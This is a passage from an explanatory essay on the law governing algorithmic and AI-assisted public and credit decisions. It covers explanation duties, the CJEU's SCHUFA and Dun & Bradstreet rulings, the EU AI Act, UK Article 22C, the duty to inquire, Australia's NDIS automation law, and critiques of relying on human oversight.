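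Checking decisions afterwards avoids delaying the first decision, but the checks can also come too late to help. *An inspection of administrative reviews*, by the UK's immigration inspector (ICIBI), examined in 2025 how the Home Office reconsiders decisions that applicants think are wrong. Applicants, except those refused entry at the border, waited so long for a response that the inspector no longer considered the process an effective remedy, even when it corrected the mistake.

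## Legal duties to inquire, give reasons and allow review

An agency that adopts safeguards voluntarily can drop them when money or staff run short, so people who lose a care place or a loan also need rules they can enforce. Many existing rules apply only to decisions that a machine makes alone, so they would not cover most of the harm described so far. ICE's supervisors, naviHealth's medical directors and Australia's assessment delegates signed decisions themselves, after a tool had produced a prediction or a recommendation.

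### Why people with power owe explanations

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Lazar (2022) starts from power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Software concentrates this power. For example, the head of the company behind COMPAS, an American risk score, could tell its engineers to use a different definition of fairness and so affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, nobody could have done that without going through legislatures or courts.

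Lazar argues that such power needs more than good results to be acceptable. The people who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it. When they govern others, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that both conditions hold. He calls this the publicity requirement, and those in power can meet it only if they can explain their decisions. They owe the explanation to the whole political community as well as to the person the decision went against.

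This directly challenges the philosophers who would accept an opaque tool as long as someone can show that its decisions are correct. In the care-place example, the agency might persuade A's family that B needed the place more, but the family still wouldn't know who chose the weights, whether anyone consulted the public, or whether the agency had the power to ration places this way.

Lazar also requires that an explanation produce justified understanding, since people can feel that they understand something when they don't. Whether an explanation does this depends on the audience and its purpose. Few citizens could judge a set of regression equations, so in practice most would have to rely on auditors, journalists and courts that can. A public account of the whole system may also do little to help one family facing an appeal deadline. Lazar regards arguments for an individual's right to an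 explanation as complementary to his own.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

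In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited how far a bank could avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve each refusal. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score that predicted whether a woman would repay her debts, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

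Otherwise, the court reasoned, an applicant might be unable to get an explanation from either company. The lender usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency, which does know, could deny having made a decision.

The ruling therefore covers some decisions that a person signs, but it doesn't specify how strongly that person must rely on the score for the ruling to apply. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every instance, which made reliance easy to infer. If a lender instead refuses 70 of every 100 people with low scores, its staff may be following the score except in obvious cases, or they may be examining each file and often agreeing with the score. Only evidence of what staff looked at can show which is happening, and applicants rarely have it.

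### What an explanation must contain

People subject to such a decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

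The requirement to describe what was actually applied in reaching the decision should rule out a plausible reason that a person or language model writes afterwards. Stating what would have changed the result resembles sensitivity analysis. For example, an applicant who learns that one old unpaid bill made the difference can check whether the bill was hers.

But the explanation can meet the court's standard and still be only a fit-to-model justification. A's family could learn that A would have come first with a need rating of 9 instead of 8. They would know what to argue about, but the explanation wouldn't show that the rating was wrong or that the agency should have asked who lives with A.

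Companies often refuse to give explanations, citing trade secrets. The court ruled that in such cases the company must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, which include those used to decide who gets public benefits, assess creditworthiness, and price life and health insurance. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. An organisation that uses one must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. An arrangement like Australia's, in which assessors must accept the funding level, would be hard to reconcile with that duty.

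Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. The decision must significantly affect them, and they must think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because the article doesn't limit the right to decisions based "solely" on the output, the right still applies when an official signs off on the decision.

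The Act's main gap is its definition of AI. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so the Act probably wouldn't cover Robodebt's income averaging or Stanford's vaccine point system, both of which caused harm without machine learning. The GDPR has no such exclusion, so even dividing a year's income by 26 on a computer counts as automated processing.

The human-oversight duties are not yet in force. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The right to an explanation depends on the same category of high-risk systems, so applicants probably can't count on it before December 2027 either.

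### Article 22C in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten the rule on automated decisions. The new Article 22C has applied since 5 February 2026. It covers significant decisions that use personal data and are based solely on automated processing (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). People subject to these decisions have a right to receive information about them, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

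These rights don't apply where human involvement is meaningful, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. The new law requires anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's health, reliability or finances. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by a London public-sector technology body and a law firm, points out that profiling is strictly the stage before a decision. Under the SCHUFA ruling, that earlier stage can count as the decision. However, the ruling came after the UK had left the EU, so British courts may consider it but don't have to follow it.

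The table applies these rules to an invented office that uses a score to refuse care places. It assumes that the AI Act's duties are in force and that the scoring tool counts as high-risk AI.

| How the office uses the score | EU GDPR, Article 22 | UK GDPR, Article 22C | EU AI Act, Article 86 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software sends the refusal and nobody reads the file | Applies | Applies | Applies |
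| An official signs every refusal the score suggests without reading the file | Applies | Probably applies | Applies |
| An official reads the file, gives the score great weight and usually follows it | May apply, after SCHUFA | Probably doesn't apply | Applies |
| An official visits the applicant and treats the score as one fact among many | Probably doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | May apply |

In the third row, a British applicant could lose the Article 22C rights because an official read the file, even if the file omits the fact that matters. An official who reads every page about A and finds nothing about living alone has been meaningfully involved but still makes the wrong decision.

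### The duty to inquire

Applicants not covered by Article 22C can still rely on the ordinary law on how public bodies make decisions. Huq argues that one part of that law, the duty to inquire, suits AI-assisted decisions particularly well.

The duty takes its name from a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, in north-west England. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives, but a newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools. That meant selecting pupils before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the new council's plan was unreasonable and ordered it to go ahead with comprehensives.

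Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the minister had asked himself the correct question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The correct question was whether it was unreasonable for the council to proceed, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them, so Lord Diplock thought he had not informed himself adequately.

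Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, officials should look into the suitability and reliability of the system as well as the facts of the case. How far they must go depends on the law they are applying and how heavily they rely on the tool. An official who uses a length-of-stay forecast to book a meeting would need to know little about it, but one who uses it to end someone's care should find out whether anyone has validated it for similar patients.

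This covers the decisions that Article 22C leaves out, because the duty falls on the official who signs. It would also make fit-to-model justification harder. An official who says "The score was 5.8" has only described the output, and the court could ask what the official knew about the score that made it worth following.

Courts rarely intervene in how public bodies make inquiries. In the Plantagenet Alliance case of 2014, about the reburial of Richard III, the court explained that a public body decides for itself what inquiries to make and how far to pursue them. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it had the information it needed. The missing information must be so important that the decision was irrational without it, and it is not enough that further inquiry would have been sensible or desirable. A later case, Balajigari, added that the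 wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant facts.

Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. He suggests stricter review where a system puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate, because a tool's reliability becomes central to a rational decision once an authority relies heavily on the tool.

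Their disagreement matters most when an authority has made inquiries, but poor ones. Suppose a council relies on a supplier's brochure reporting 90 per cent accuracy in another country. A court applying the ordinary standard might accept that a reasonable council could have thought this was enough. A court using Craig's more searching review could ask whether the figure held for local residents and for the outcome that mattered. An authority that made no inquiries could lose under either approach.

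Huq is arguing for how judges should apply the duty, so a claimant could not yet treat his conclusion as settled law. In a lecture, the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales discussed where judicial review is suited to scrutinising AI and automated decisions in government and where it is "not yet adequately suited" (Sales (2025)). Even a successful claimant usually gets only a fresh decision, which may go the same way. People may also never learn that a tool was involved, because English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, although statutes and fairness often require them.

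### Australia's planned framework

Australia has no general law on automated decisions by government, but by 2024 it had 46 separate provisions letting a computer make decisions under particular Acts. The Robodebt inquiry recommended considering a single legal framework, and the Attorney-General's Department held a consultation on one. In a May submission to the Senate from the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) complained that nothing had been published since.

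On 20 July 2026 the Australian government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework for fair, accurate and transparent decisions, one of five AI safety priorities, according to the technology news site iTnews. This policy decision came without a draft law. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026), noted that the government had yet to decide which systems the rules would cover, what explanations people would get, how they could appeal and who would enforce the rules. It is therefore unclear whether the framework will cover decisions that a person signs.

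Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. The bill's page on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), has a machine-written summary that describes risk assessments, meaningful explanations, a public register of systems, and a human override for high-risk uses. The bill would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements. OPAX lists it as still before parliament.

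One narrower duty does cover decisions that people sign. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make using personal information, and the kinds where a program does something "substantially and directly related" to making the decision, as Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More* explains. A score that an official relies on would often qualify. The disclosure is general, so people learn that an agency uses a tool but not what happened in their own case.

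In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published a check of the websites of 23 agencies authorised to use automated decision-making. Only four disclosed that they used it, and none had published a policy on how they used it, iTnews reported.

### "Evaluative determinations" in disability insurance

While the general framework was still a plan, parliament passed a law allowing much more automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. The bill allowed computer programs to make an "evaluative determination", defined as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind.

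Brennan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a benefit payable to anyone listed as a citizen on a certain database. A computer can check the list as well as a person can. By contrast, deciding whether a support is "reasonable and necessary" under the scheme requires judgement about value for money, whether the support works, and how much families can do. Two careful people could disagree about the answer. Brennan and colleagues know of no earlier Australian law that explicitly lets a computer exercise discretion.

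The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing describes the power more modestly in *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), as being for "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments", with appropriate safeguards and oversight. Faster payments would help people who depend on them. But the definition includes discretion and states of mind, so it permits far more than processing payments, whatever the present government intends.

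Laws often let an official use a power only if the official is satisfied that something is true. Being satisfied is a state of mind, which is an odd thing to ask of software. A program can still print "satisfied" when a score passes a threshold. If the law treats that printout as the official's own satisfaction, the legal test becomes whether the score passes the threshold, and a person the model has misjudged will find it harder to argue that the decision was unlawful.

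That makes merits review especially important. A merits reviewer considers afresh what the right decision is, whereas a court usually considers only whether the decision was lawful. Brennan and colleagues found that the bill as introduced limited internal and external review of automated decisions. They asked parliament to preserve merits review wherever it would have been available for a human decision, and to let officers replace an automated decision with a better one.

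In July the House of Representatives agreed to an amendment requiring the agency that runs the scheme to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. It also added an independent review in 2029 of the changes, which must cover people's rights to review and appeal. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) summarises further amendments from August, none of which concerns automation. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the scheme's website (NDIS (2026)).

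### Can people supervise the tools?

Most of these rules are based on the assumption that a person who reviews a tool's output will catch its mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) tested that assumption against research on how people use algorithms. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 laws or proposed laws, and found two flaws in the policies.

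The first is that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. Green concluded that the vast majority of research supports this. The findings on bail judges' overrides, described earlier, partly support him. In the Dutch experiments, people deferred no more to algorithms than to human experts, but an official who defers equally to both is still a poor check on either.

The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that policymakers may approve a tool they would otherwise reject because they believe a person will catch its errors. Suppose a tool is wrong in 150 of every 1,000 cases. A legislature would not let it decide alone, but approves it on condition that officials review every result. If the officials correct 30 of the mistakes and introduce none of their own, 120 remain, and the review requirement has made a bad tool look acceptable. Agencies and suppliers can then blame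 front-line staff for failing to catch the rest, much as Australia's health department blamed its aged care assessors.

Removing the human reviewer would also remove a way to correct mistakes. ICE's supervisors, for example, caught the tool's mistake about expedited removal without waiting for an audit. Green agrees that governments shouldn't simply leave decisions to algorithms, and he doesn't want to ban the tools either. He objects to treating a reviewer's presence as proof that a tool is safe. The cases also suggest that a reviewer needs real power, which the acting chairman of the humanities agency lacked.

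Green would replace this reliance on individuals with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that any proposed human review works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a person checking. The agency would publish its justification and could start using the algorithm only after democratic review and approval.

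This would have required ICE to produce evidence for its points early, and Australia's health department to show early that its funding levels matched people's needs. It would also help meet Lazar's publicity requirement, since the public could see who had approved a tool and why. But it would cause delay, which matters if the existing human decisions are worse than the tool's. A single approval also wouldn't cover later changes, such as ICE removing release as a possible recommendation, so any substantial change to the weights or possible recommendations should require a new approval.

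Parliamentary approval is not enough if it covers only a general power. Australia's parliament authorised computers to make evaluative determinations without a particular program to examine. The seven days' notice gives people time to read about a new arrangement before it begins, but Green's scheme would also require the agency to wait until somebody approved it.
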